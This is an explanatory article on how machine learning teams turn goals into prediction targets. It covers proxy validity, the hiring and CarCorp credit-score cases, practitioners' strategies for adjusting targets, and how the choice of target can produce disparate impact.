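# How problem formulation in applied machine learning fits objectives to the available data

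## How a goal becomes a prediction target

Problem formulation is the step in a machine learning project where people turn a goal stated in ordinary words into a task they can train and score a model on. For example, a hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, a school wants to know which students are struggling, and a sales firm wants to hire good staff. A computer cannot work on these goals directly, so somebody has to choose a recorded quantity for the model to predict, often from records that other people made for other purposes. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, argued that whether people judge a project fair often depends as much on this choice as on any property of the finished model.

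The usual method is supervised learning, and *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives a standard textbook account of it. It starts from past cases. Each case has features (written X), which are the recorded facts the model uses to make its prediction, and a label, which is the value of the outcome for that case. The outcome is called the target variable (written Y). A training program searches a family of formulas for one whose outputs are close to the labels, for instance by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. The result is a function f, and f(X) is a guess at Y for a new case. A formula can fit its training cases by reproducing chance patterns in them, so the builders hold some cases out of training and score the model on those. One common score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases in which the guess equals the label. Another is the area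 under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores of this kind measure only predictive performance, which is how well the model predicts the target variable.

### An employer looks for good salespeople

Passi and Barocas give the example of a firm that wants to hire good salespeople. The employer might have personable applicants in mind, but it is hard to define "personable" and to measure it. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer may define a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales, which turns hiring into a problem of forecasting revenue.

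*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, which included questionnaires, games and video interviews. The survey dates from April 2019, and the market has changed since. Eight of the vendors built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or how long people stayed. If a client chooses sales, its current employees take the assessment, and their answers become X and their sales records become Y. The vendor fits a model to these pairs and uses it to score applicants, who have no sales records at the firm.

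### Construct, proxy and gap

In everyday use, "the outcome" can refer to several different things without distinguishing them. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) uses a notation that separates them.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Y* | the construct: a quality that matters but that nobody can observe directly | being a good salesperson |
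| U | the outcomes on record | sales credits, review scores, length of stay |
| g | the rule that turns recorded outcomes into a target | average monthly sales over a year, relative to colleagues |
| Y = g(U) | the proxy target: a target variable that stands in for the construct | each employee's resulting sales figure |
| X | the features | answers to the assessment |
| f | the model | the formula that predicts the sales figure from the answers |

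Defining g takes several decisions even when the records include a sales column. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied sales workers at 131 US firms. They averaged each person's sales over twelve months because sales come in bursts, and took logarithms because a few people sell far more than the rest. They also compared each worker with others at the same firm in the same month. They had to measure sales by revenue because the records did not include profit margins. A hiring model with the same target would rate someone who sells a lot at a loss as highly as someone who brings in the same revenue at a profit.

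The number of possible rules also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no outcomes, used singly or joined in pairs by "or", already make 55 candidate targets.

The goal is what the people behind a project say they want, in this case "hire good salespeople". The proxy objective is what the system is optimised for, when that differs from the goal. Here, it is to rank the applicants with the highest predicted sales first. The gap is the difference between the goal and the proxy objective. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct, so it concerns how Y relates to Y*, whereas predictive performance concerns how f(X) relates to Y.

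The gap depends on the firm's actual goal. If the firm cares only about this year's revenue, sales are hardly a proxy at all, and anyone who objects to the system is objecting to the goal. Even a perfect measure of Y* would not always close the gap. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a police force that aims to reduce crime. Accurate forecasts of where crimes will happen may only lead officers to observe more crimes and make more arrests. The force would need to run experiments to learn whether police action deters crime, and that is a different and harder task than prediction.

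### Why a test score cannot check the target

Both f and g can be wrong, but a team can test only f in the ordinary way. To train and score f, the team needs cases with both X and Y, which it has. Doing the same for g would require cases with both U and Y*, but the data have no column for Y*. If they did, the team would predict Y* directly and would not need g. As Guo and colleagues point out, standard procedures can therefore handle f, while people who know the field have to judge whether Y is a fair stand-in for Y*.

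Suppose a firm labels employees "good" or "not good" by their sales. A model's predictions match the labels for a share a of held-out employees, and the labels are correct for a share b of them. With only two categories, the model is right about who is good when the prediction matches the label and the label is correct, or when neither is true, because the two errors cancel out. So if a and b add up to at least 1, the model is right for a share between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. If a is 90% and b is 70%, that share is between 60% and 80%. Raising a to 100% makes it exactly 70%, which may be better or worse than before. The firm can calculate a from its test results, but it can't calculate b that way.

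Testing a model on held-out data does not show whether its labels match the goal, because the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, which developers of policing and criminal justice models often use as a proxy for crime. If arrest records misstate who committed crimes, they do so in the test data too, and the score measures only how well the model predicts arrests.

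Personnel psychologists faced this difficulty long before machine learning vendors did, and named it the criterion problem. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they can validate a predictor, such as an entrance test, against a measure of job performance, but they generally have no "ultimate" criterion for validating the measure itself.

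Some evidence about g is still available. A firm can check its sales figures against something else it cares about, and Benson and colleagues did roughly that. They had records on 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers. Workers with double the sales were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Among those promoted, though, double the earlier sales was associated with a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales. That second estimate is noisy, and nobody can observe how the workers who were passed over would have managed. But the same pattern appeared among people who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many that month. So if "good employee" includes "could one day run the team", sales figures miss part of it and may even favor people who would manage worse. The firms may know this and accept it, since the prospect of promotion motivates people to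 sell. Subordinates' sales are also just one recorded outcome, which leaves out margins and much else, so the check compares one proxy with another.

### What shapes the choice of g

If no test can determine g, the choice in practice depends heavily on what data are available. Raghavan and colleagues note that many companies keep no comprehensive, accessible data on how their employees perform, so whoever builds the assessment works with what the client has. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the result a "target of convenience". The sales records that Benson and colleagues used came from software that firms run to calculate pay, and were not designed to define a good employee.

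The firm also has sales figures only for the people it hired, so it cannot find out how rejected applicants would have done. A model fitted to current staff therefore tends to favour applicants who resemble them.

Possible targets also differ in how clean their labels are. Performance reviews sound closer to "good employee" than revenue does, but a manager writes them, so the labels reflect that manager's prejudices. Sales figures depend less on a manager's opinion and more on which territory or product the firm assigned. The two measures can favor quite different people. Vinchur et al. (1998), in *A Metaanalytic Review of Predictors of Job-Performance for Salespeople*, pooled earlier studies and found that general cognitive ability correlated at .40 with ratings of salespeople but at only .04 with their objective sales. An ability test would therefore matter a lot in a model that predicts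 ratings and very little in one that predicts sales. The correlations don't show which target is closer to Y*. Barocas and colleagues consider bias in the target's definition especially serious because it is certain to carry over into the predictions, while bias in a feature may not.

A target is also no use if X contains too little information to predict it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance, and one would go ahead with a project only at an AUC of 0.7 or more. They were more flexible about validity. Compromising on the ideal target can be worthwhile, however. Guo and colleagues describe early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians would like the warning twelve hours before onset, when there may be too few signs for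 a reliable forecast. A model that predicts sepsis six or three hours ahead gives less warning than clinicians want, but may still do patients more good because its predictions are dependable. The sales firm would face a similar choice between predicting first-year sales and predicting someone's contribution over a decade.

Standard supervised learning also limits the form a target can take, because it produces a category, a number or a ranking and generally works towards one target at a time. A good salesperson, however, sells, deals honestly with customers, helps new colleagues and stays for a while. Builders can combine these qualities into a weighted sum, though Barocas and colleagues observe that such composites soon become unwieldy and that people rarely debate them properly. They can also be troublesome to run. The head of a data science team at an education company told Guerdan and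 colleagues that the team had abandoned a model with several outcomes, partly because it made for "flakier code".

A team should sometimes collect better data, but money is not the only obstacle. Even the ordinary route requires employees to take the assessment. Some will refuse or have no time, and those who do take part may not resemble the applicants. A data scientist at a mathematics tutoring platform told Guerdan and colleagues that extra tests would have given the team better labels but were still inadvisable, because they take lesson time from pupils whose calendar is already crowded. In hiring, no amount of money would completely solve the problem. Raghavan and colleagues hold that it is impossible in practice even to define an objective measure of a "good" employee.

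Dropping the model does not remove the difficulty either. A manager who reads applications by hand also relies on some idea of a good employee, and vendors argue, with some justification, that subjective judgement and skewed past experience are at least as common in ordinary hiring. Writing g down lets other people see and dispute it, but attention then tends to move to f, which comes with a score.

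### Four views of the gap

People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some see fitting a goal to the available data as skilled and necessary work, in which good practitioners find serviceable targets that no advance plan would have produced. Critics reply that the fitting changes the goal without anyone quite deciding to change it, as Passi and Barocas argue from their fieldwork on a car-finance project. A measurement specialist would treat the difference between Y and Y* as an error that better measures and statistical correction can reduce. Others hold that certain goals have no acceptable target, and that no model should be built for them.

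Researchers disagree about facts as well as principles. One factual question is whether accuracy scores draw people away from the goal, which Guo and colleagues set out to test in an experiment. Others are how much a different prediction target changes who gets the job or the treatment, and whether anyone can detect the gap between target and goal from the data at hand. The disagreement extends to general-purpose AI models, whose developers optimise much harder than any sales firm does and can also pay people for new feedback. There, researchers disagree about whether stronger optimisation widens the gap and whether data created for the purpose can eliminate it.

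## The view that fitting goals to data is skilled and necessary work

A hospital manager may want fewer emergency admissions, and a head teacher may want to stop pupils falling behind, but neither goal is a prediction task. Passi and Barocas quote Provost and Fawcett's remark that business problems are rarely classification or regression problems. Someone has to turn them into such problems, and defenders of this work consider it a skill that every project needs.

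Defenders of this view also argue that collecting new data is usually too expensive. A school that wants to predict which pupils are falling behind could, in principle, define "falling behind" precisely, design a test for it and give the test to thousands of pupils over several years. Few projects have the money for that, so the team chooses a target from what the school already records, such as marks, attendance and logins to the homework site. Every candidate will have faults. But the school has to decide whom to help anyway, so on this view it is fairer to compare the model with how the school would decide without it than to compare the target with a perfect measure that nobody is going to collect.

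The statistician David Hand gives an example of a workable stand-in. An airline needs to know whether the passengers on a flight weigh more in total than the plane may carry. It could weigh them all together, but in practice it multiplies an estimated average weight by the number of passengers. The result will rarely be exactly right, but the airline can still use it to decide when to ask for volunteers to leave the flight. Because weight is observable, the airline could also weigh the passengers on a few flights to find out how far off its estimates are. The school can't check its stand-in this way, because it has no direct measure of "falling behind".

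### From statistical advice to a standard process

Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, argued that turning a researcher's question into a statistical one is among the hardest parts of an advising statistician's job, and arguably more important than the rigour of the mathematics that follows. An approximation to the question people want to ask, provided they know it is an approximation, is better than a correct answer to an irrelevant question. In a later article for the statistics magazine *Significance*, he used a distinction he credits to George Box, between the "big approximation" people make when they replace their problem with a formal one and the "small approximation" they make when they solve the formal one. In a machine learning project, choosing the target rule g belongs to the big approximation and fitting the model f to the small one.

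In one of Hand's examples, the choice of measure determines which of two types of car is more fuel-efficient. An English and a French researcher each compare two cars of each type. The type 1 cars run 1 mile and 4 miles on a gallon, and the type 2 cars both run 2 miles. The English researcher averages miles per gallon and finds type 1 better, by 2.5 to 2. The French researcher averages gallons per mile and finds type 2 better, because its cars use 0.5 gallons each, while the type 1 cars use 1 gallon and 0.25 gallons, an average of 0.625. Both calculations are correct. Hand resolves the disagreement by asking how people use cars. They usually have a fixed distance to cover and want to know how much fuel it will take, so gallons per mile suits the question better. In the published discussion of the paper, M. C. Jones suggested the geometric mean, which for two cars is the square root of the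 product of their values. It produces a tie in either unit. The same data therefore support three different answers, and choosing among them requires knowledge of how people use cars.

Hand, however, only partly supports this view. His main complaint was that statisticians too readily replaced a client's question with a mathematically convenient one, and he wanted them to settle the question first and plan the data around it. But he accepted that clients often can't state their aims exactly. Someone who wants a rule for classifying cases, for instance, may be unable to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. He thought it unreasonable to be too strict about this, since a research hypothesis may itself only approximate what people want to know.

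Other statisticians in the discussion came closer to treating the work as a craft. Chris Chatfield said that nobody could make the process fully objective and that it would continue to depend largely on experience. Donald Preece pointed out that "the client" is usually a team or committee whose members want different things, so the statistician has to be good at compromise and at recognising which aims are lost in a particular compromise. That second requirement is demanding, and it is a useful standard for judging the later practice.

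Two years later, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, described a field that started from data it already had. Businesses and laboratories had filled large databases and wanted to know what else they could do with the contents. Fayyad and his colleagues used "data mining" only for the step in which an algorithm searches for patterns, the seventh of nine in their process. The first step is to understand the field and identify the customer's goal, and the fifth is to match that goal to a method, such as classification or regression. They noted that most earlier research had concentrated on the seventh step, but they thought the others were at least as important in practice. Citing Hand, they observed that a large part of the effort in an application can go into asking the right question.

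Fayyad and colleagues gave less help with how to ask it. They called the choice of algorithm "something of an art" and warned that a database may lack important fields if nobody designed it for discovery. Their running example is an invented dataset of 23 bank borrowers, each already marked as having defaulted or as being in good standing, so the bank has its target before the analysis begins.

In 2000 a consortium of companies published a fuller procedure, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, in *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000). Passi and Barocas describe it as the most widely adopted model of its kind. The consortium included the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, the software firm SPSS, the computer company NCR and the insurer OHRA, and it received funding from the European Commission. Its founders had developed their methods by trial and error and wanted to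 spare newcomers the same process. The companies' announcement, in KDnuggets' *CRISP-DM 1.0 proposal published* (2000), promised both novices and experts "a complete blueprint" for a project.

The process has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. In the first phase, analysts find out what the business wants and then start "converting this knowledge into a data mining problem definition". Chapman and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants to increase catalogue sales to existing customers. Its data mining goal might be to forecast each customer's widget purchases from the price, demographic information and what the customer has bought in the last three years. Their detailed advice on this conversion, which fills about a page, is to translate the business questions into data mining goals, decide what type of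 problem it is, and set technical criteria for success, such as a level of accuracy. They do not explain how to get from catalogue sales to the widget forecast. The forecast may also be the wrong target, because the customers who buy the most widgets may be people who would have bought them without a catalogue, so an accurate model might not help the firm sell more.

Chapman and colleagues warned that analysts who neglect the client's real aims may produce "the right answers to the wrong questions", and they distinguished technical success from business success. They also recommended redefining the problem where that helps. A firm that wants to keep its customers might do better to predict whether they will keep a particular product, because by the time a customer is about to leave altogether it may be too late to do anything. Defenders of the craft have this kind of change in mind, where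 the new target is further from the wording of the goal but the firm can act on it.

Passi and Barocas call the conversion step "underspecified in the extreme". This is fair, though people writing guidance for every industry could hardly specify which column a hospital or a carmaker should predict. Hand mentions a suggestion that a statistician needs at least three years in a field to become competent in it. If that is roughly right, no general manual could supply the missing knowledge, and newcomers would still have to learn much of the job by trial and error.

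### Making do with what is at hand

To learn what practitioners do at this point, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare for about an hour each between September and December 2023. Participants first described a past project, how the team had picked its target, and whether they had ever doubted the choice. They then imagined building a model to find patients with high "medical acuity" or students who were "academically at-risk", and said which outcomes on a list of recorded ones would make better or worse targets. Finally, the interviewer showed them how well models could predict each outcome and asked them to reconsider.

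The researchers describe the data scientists' work as bricolage, a French word for tinkering or do-it-yourself. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used it for making the most of available resources. In his account, an engineer obtains materials to suit a plan, while a bricoleur keeps a stock of odds and ends and tries them in different arrangements until something works. Sherry Turkle later observed programmers working this way, although their teachers had taught them to plan from the top down. Measuring mathematical proficiency from the top down would mean defining it, writing a test for it and then collecting scores. The data scientists instead began with existing scores, clicks or diagnostic codes and worked out what these could stand for.

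Data scientists judged a possible target by its validity, predictive performance, simplicity, portability to other places or institutions, and the resources needed to build and maintain it. These criteria often conflicted. A data scientist in animal health used coarse health information so that the model could work across different clinics. Another, in education, built a model that combined several outcomes into a measure of student "engagement". When the model showed no improvement in engagement from a new feature, software engineers and product managers questioned the model. The data scientist found it easier to defend a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data", partly because it was simpler. The change also gave people with a stake in the feature some influence over how the company would measure its success.

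When a target fell short, the participants had five main strategies for changing the task. The quickest was piggybacking, or borrowing a formulation from an earlier project. One participant, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so. This saves time and makes results easier to compare, but the formulation can fail in a new setting. The head of a team building an automatic essay scorer adopted the field's usual performance measure, quadratic weighted kappa. It measures agreement between two sets of scores and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Essays could earn up to six points, and the model predicted twos, threes, fours and fives accurately but almost never gave a six. Some students would make 30 to 60 attempts at a perfect score. The team eventually chose a measure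 that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of full marks. Guerdan and colleagues take this as evidence that teams need to see what a working model does, as well as analyse an established method in theory.

Composing combines several outcomes into one target. A researcher wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students from their high school records. Grades alone would not separate work ethic from other causes of success, so the researcher fitted a regression that predicted a student's grade average from standardised test scores. The researcher then used the residual, the actual average minus the predicted one, as the measure of work ethic. For example, a student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 has a residual of −0.5, which the researcher would take as a warning sign.

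Some evidence supported this interpretation. While teaching a first-year class, the researcher found that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing than others to copy homework. The predictions also closely matched who stayed in college and graduated. But the residual contains everything that separates grades from test scores, including illness, a paid job, generous marking and a bad day at the test. Several of these could also affect whether a student graduates, so the graduation figures show that the number is useful for prediction, but not that it measures work ethic. The copying is more direct evidence of work ethic, though it comes from one teacher's observations.

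In swapping, the data scientist replaces the outcome. A participant who was modelling complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and changed to a measure of kidney function that was more closely related to the available biomarkers. Some of the kidney biomarkers used as features were also closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so the model may have been partly recovering that definition instead of forecasting a complication. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, and said that the problem would matter more in a clinic. For a patient or doctor, a good forecast of kidney disease does not replace a forecast of heart disease.

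Bridging, a more ambitious approach, replaces an outcome that is hard to collect with one that is easy to collect and plentiful, and checks the substitute wherever both are available. The data scientist at the mathematics tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewritten content helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A paper had suggested that performance on a certain early lesson was a good proxy for reading ability. The team trained a neural network to predict test performance from pupils' interactions with that lesson, and checked its predictions against the scores it did have. It then used the model to identify probable weak readers in the other schools, and found that the new content had helped them considerably. The data scientist called the project "a really big success". The check depends on the schools with test scores being similar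 enough to those without, but the team had at least compared its proxy with a closer measure of reading ability.

Refining keeps the outcome but adjusts its definition. Diseases are defined much more vaguely in animal medicine than in human medicine, which has a mature system of disease codes, and vets found it difficult to define diabetes in dogs using recorded data. A data scientist and a vet therefore went through clinical notes to find animals that the current definition misclassified, and added rules to correct the errors, such as one based on white blood cell count. They repeated this 20 to 30 times. The data scientist would accept a definition that mislabeled 10% of diseases as long as it covered the main features of the condition.

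Participants also looked for faults in other ways. One pointed out that a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because of crowding or a shortage of staff, which makes length of stay a doubtful measure of how sick someone is. Another compared the share of patients with a diagnostic code to the known prevalence of the disease. The essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers on its staff to explain why a rater had given a particular score. These checks required knowledge of hospitals and schools, and a standard accuracy report would not have included any of them. One participant gave up a project on coeliac disease after finding a flaw that no change of formulation could repair.

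The interviews are good evidence that such skill exists, but they can't show how often it succeeds. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and many of their most inventive examples came from very experienced people. They also interviewed only data scientists, and the pupils, patients, teachers and clinicians might have judged some of the targets differently.

### Firm about performance, flexible about validity

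The interviews also contain the main evidence against this view. Participants often accepted weaker validity for a formulation that was simpler or needed fewer resources, while several kept a fixed minimum for predictive performance, such as the AUC of 0.7. A model at that level ranks a positive case above a negative one 70% of the time, but the recorded labels determine which cases count as positive, so a team can meet the threshold with a model that predicts the wrong outcome well.

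Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people are strict about performance because it fits into a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. They call it "standard erosion" when a team relaxes a criterion over successive rounds of revision, and they found signs of it in several projects. This could easily happen without anyone intending it. A project with an AUC of 0.65 stops, so the team looks for a change that will raise the figure. If the change also makes the target less valid, the team may have no threshold for stopping. The swap from heart to kidney outcomes fits this pattern, because the team made it in response to poor predictions of heart outcomes. Bridging and refining are easier to defend, because the data scientist could learn from test scores or a vet's judgement that the target was wrong.

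Participants adjusted their standards to the stakes. The tutoring specialist thought an imperfect measure was acceptable for evaluating lesson content but would have been stricter about a model for university admissions. That seems sensible, but a target can stay in use after the original project ends. If later teams build on published work, an outcome that was good enough to demonstrate a method could become the precedent for a model that doctors use.

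Guerdan and colleagues accept that the practice needs reform but don't want to replace it with top-down planning. Under one existing proposal, preregistration, a team would have to fix its formulation before training a model. They object that this would prevent the trial and revision by which people discover what their data can support. They compare preregistration with urban renewal schemes that destroyed working neighbourhoods, and with rigid software planning that later gave way to more flexible methods. These comparisons make the worry plausible but are not evidence about prediction targets.

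They propose instead that teams change the target while keeping the standards fixed. Before starting, a team would set a minimum for every criterion, including validity, and would stop if no available target could meet them all. They also propose software for comparing the accuracy and drawbacks of possible targets side by side, and forums where practitioners could share strategies. A team could test a model on "anchor points", cases that experts already know to be positive or negative for the construct. The study did not test any of these proposals.

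Setting a minimum for validity as definite as 0.7 will be the hard part. One suggested standard is a required level of agreement between an automatic essay scorer and human experts. That would be easy to enforce, but the experts may themselves reward length or polish over the quality the school cares about. Anchor points could do better where experts agree on clear cases, although the difficult decisions usually concern unclear ones.

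More data would sometimes be better than more ingenuity, as the tutoring specialist recognised. If a "magical oracle" had offered the team all the data it wanted, the team would have collected test results for everyone and would not have needed the early lesson. Guerdan and colleagues therefore also want tools that estimate, before anyone pays for a new data source, how much it would improve a project. A team could then find out whether it has to work with the data it already has.

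## The view that fitting goals to data changes the goals

Passi and Barocas argue that the goal itself changes as a team looks for a target to serve it, whereas defenders of the craft tend to assume that the goal stays fixed. They see a problem formulation as a product of the available data and methods as much as of anyone's aims, with part of the work consisting of "making the objectives fit the data science process". They take the general idea from historians and sociologists of science, who found that scientists' methods influence which questions they ask and how they define what they measure. Their evidence for machine learning comes mainly from one project, in which a company set out to supply better sales leads and ended up trying to predict whether people's credit scores were above 500.

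### From better leads to a credit score

CarCorp (a pseudonym) collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had low credit scores, roughly between 300 and 600, or short credit histories. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers, few of whom could afford to collect their own. In 2017 it processed close to two million leads. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, and the data science team at CarCorp's parent company took on the job.

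People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some tied quality to the person's salary, while others thought a lead was good if the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the person could get financing. But dealers had different rules for approving loans, so one might finance a person whom another would turn away. The two teams therefore agreed that a lead was good for a particular dealer if that dealer would finance the person. The model would match each lead to the dealer most likely to do so.

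A model of that kind learns from past approvals, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, since they gained little by doing so. The data scientists said matching was impossible without more of this data and told the business team to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They settled on credit scores, which dealers relied on heavily. CarCorp had scores for only about 100,000 leads, a tenth of the total. US law prevented it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, which people had no reason to give to a firm that made no lending decisions. The scores it did have came from lending agencies or from people's own reports to its business affiliates. Even so, adding them as a feature had improved CarCorp's predictions of who could get financing. Its analysts had struggled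 to predict the missing scores with traditional statistics and hoped machine learning could do it, so the credit score went from being a feature to being the target.

Suppliers reported the scores as ranges, and each drew its ranges differently. A score of 490 might fall in 476–525 in one supplier's data and 451–500 in another's, so the ranges could not serve as categories for a model. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts proposed using a single threshold of 500, because market research and word of mouth in the trade indicated that people with scores above it were much more likely to get a loan. The model would then only have to predict whether a person's score was above 500. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes what is evidently the same project under different pseudonyms. Its dated notes show that the team was treating the task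 as matching around 31 May 2017 and was using the threshold by 13 June.

Many leads had scores in the 476–525 range, around the threshold of 500, and the models did little better than a coin flip at separating those above it from those below. Free tax data for each zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist said he couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it, and the team decided against it. According to Passi and Jackson, he later reached an accuracy of 76% by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range. This meant that 76% of the leads the model placed above 500 belonged there, and how good that is depends on how many of the remaining leads had scores above 500. The deletion also made the task easier than the real one, because CarCorp would still receive leads from people with scores near 500 and couldn't set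 them aside without knowing their scores.

The business team disliked the numbers, could not get an explanation of how the neural network reached its decisions, and refused even a pilot test. The company halted the project with no usable result about two months after the discussion of Experian's data.

The last formulation had another weakness that higher accuracy would not have fixed. One of CarCorp's analysts explained the value of credit scores by describing two people with nearly the same age, income and housing payment but very different scores, only one of whom the dealer could finance. Real scores distinguish these two people, but predicted scores mostly can't, because the model predicts from age, income and housing payment and gives the same score to people whose inputs are identical. To tell such people apart, the team needed new facts about each individual, which tax data by zip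 code could not supply for two people in the same neighbourhood.

### An explanation of the failure

In an interview that November, the analyst explained what had gone wrong. He said CarCorp's leads were by definition people with poor credit, and that people have poor credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset records, such as gambling or divorce. He thought a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but that distinguishing among low scores was too hard. Passi and Barocas point out that he was explaining a failure to classify credit scores. He did not mention in this explanation the project's original difficulty, which was defining a good lead. They take this as a sign that each new target had changed how people understood the project.

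This is weak evidence that anyone had forgotten the goal. The failed model was meant to predict credit scores, so an analyst explaining the failure would naturally talk about them. In the same interview, the analyst also described lead quality as the chance that a person could buy or finance a car from the dealer who received the lead, which is close to what the teams had agreed on at the start.

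Passi worked as a data scientist on the parent company's team from June to November 2017 and led two other projects there. The researchers carried out more than 50 interviews and produced over 400 pages of notes. Guerdan and colleagues describe the study as lasting eighteen months, but Passi and Barocas give six. Because Passi was on the team, he could watch people argue about ranges and thresholds in ordinary meetings, before they had settled on a neater account of the work. But Passi and Jackson acknowledge that business staff hesitated to criticise the data scientists in front of him because they regarded him as one.

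The later moves are also better documented than the earlier ones. Notes taken in June record discussions of the threshold and the Experian data. The statements of the original goal come from interviews in November, after the company had halted the project, so they depend on what people remembered or by then preferred to emphasise.

### What the two versions would do to borrowers

The change from matching to the threshold would have affected people who had never heard of the project. Suppose a woman has a credit score of 480 and one dealer has often lent to people like her. The matching model would send her details to that dealer. The threshold model, if it predicted her score correctly, would class her as impossible to finance, and perhaps no dealer would hear of her. Suppose, too, that a man has a score of 540 but belongs to a group that dealers have tended to refuse. A model trained on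 the dealers' past decisions would learn to rate him poorly. The threshold model would treat him like anyone else above 500, so dealers might consider him when they would usually have missed him.

Passi and Barocas therefore decline to call either version fairer. Someone who cares most about each person's chance of a loan may prefer matching, and someone who wants to counteract dealers' prejudices may prefer the threshold. Neither advantage is certain, however. A matching system might set a minimum probability and drop everyone below it. The threshold would correct for dealers' prejudices only to the extent that credit scores are free of similar ones. It would also wrongly reject some people whose real scores were well above 500, because it would rely on predicted scores.

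Both versions count an approval as a success, whatever the interest rate and whether or not the borrower can repay, so neither measures whether the loan is good for the borrower. A critic concerned with borrowers' interests might reject both targets, and the same objection would apply to CarCorp's original goal, which was to satisfy dealers.

### Three routes from a target to unequal treatment

The same choice can affect whole groups differently. Here Passi and Barocas draw on a law review article by Barocas and Selbst (2016), *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In American law, a practice has a disparate impact when it burdens a protected group, such as a race or sex, more than others, even if nobody intended it. The choice of target can produce a disparate impact in three ways.

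The quality an employer looks for may be more common in some groups than in others. Selecting for it may be lawful if the employer has a sound business reason for wanting it. But an employer could also choose a target variable because it tracks race or sex, which would be deliberate discrimination and hard to prove because the variable looks neutral. Or the employer could overlook another target that would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people.

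Unequal treatment can also come from records that are less accurate for some groups, such as arrests used to measure crime or medical costs used to measure medical need. Testing on held-out cases will not reveal the errors, because those cases have the same faulty labels.

A model may predict a given target less accurately for one group because the available features are less informative about that group's members. Those people will then receive more wrong decisions, even if the labels are perfect. A different target might have spread the mistakes more evenly.

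All three could have arisen at CarCorp. Credit scores may differ between groups, self-reported scores may be unreliable, and applicants with short credit histories may provide little data for a model. But Passi and Barocas report no results by group, and the company never used the model, so the case does not show that any of this happened.

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law that each definition of a "good" employee may affect protected groups differently, often in ways that are not obvious. They mentioned Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would leave their jobs and found that one of the best predictors was how far a worker lived from the workplace. Evolv decided not to use distance because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. It would probably not have faced that decision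 if its clients had defined a good employee by something other than staying in the job.

They also explained why the target matters in court. When a hiring practice has a disparate impact, the employer has to justify it, and the court first considers whether the trait the employer is looking for is related to the job. How well the model predicts that trait matters only if it is. An employer could therefore lose a case over a careless target even if its model was highly accurate.

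### Who chose the question in university financial aid?

At CarCorp, the team moved from one target to the next because it lacked the necessary data. A dispute over American university admissions raises the possibility that the technology influences the goal even before a project starts.

In financial-aid leveraging, the practice in dispute, a university tries to attract the students it wants for as little aid as possible. Passi and Barocas quote an example by the journalist Matthew Quirk. A college that charges $20,000 a year could give one poor student a full scholarship, or it could split the money into four $5,000 awards for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would each pay $15,000, so the college would take in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. To do this well, the college has to predict how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would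 change their mind. Universities still use predictive models to award aid, according to *Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2026). A policy at Trinity University classes any aid offer that depends partly on how likely the student is to attend as high-risk, and requires internal approval and a yearly review.

Danielson, in *Metaphors and Models for Data Mining Ethics*, thought that data mining itself increasingly structured how universities recruit, and that it threatened equality and meritocracy. Jack Cook, discussing a similar case, blamed the people who set the goal. He wrote that they would have got different results if they had looked for the most diverse group of students that could reach a certain graduation rate after five years. Campus Technology's *Report Proposes Ethical Practices for Use of Predictive Analytics in Higher Ed* (2017) gives Cook some support.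 A college could use the same data to help struggling students or to decide which low-income applicants are not worth recruiting. Since the data are the same in both cases, the college's intentions must account for much of the difference.

Passi and Barocas argue that Danielson and Cook both leave out the decisions that settle many of the ethical issues. Somebody at the university has to decide what counts as a good student, how to weigh quality against cost and diversity, and what to do with the predictions. A compromise between the two views would be that the technology invites certain questions and people choose to ask them, but Passi and Barocas call this "strangely unhelpful" because it skips the same decisions.

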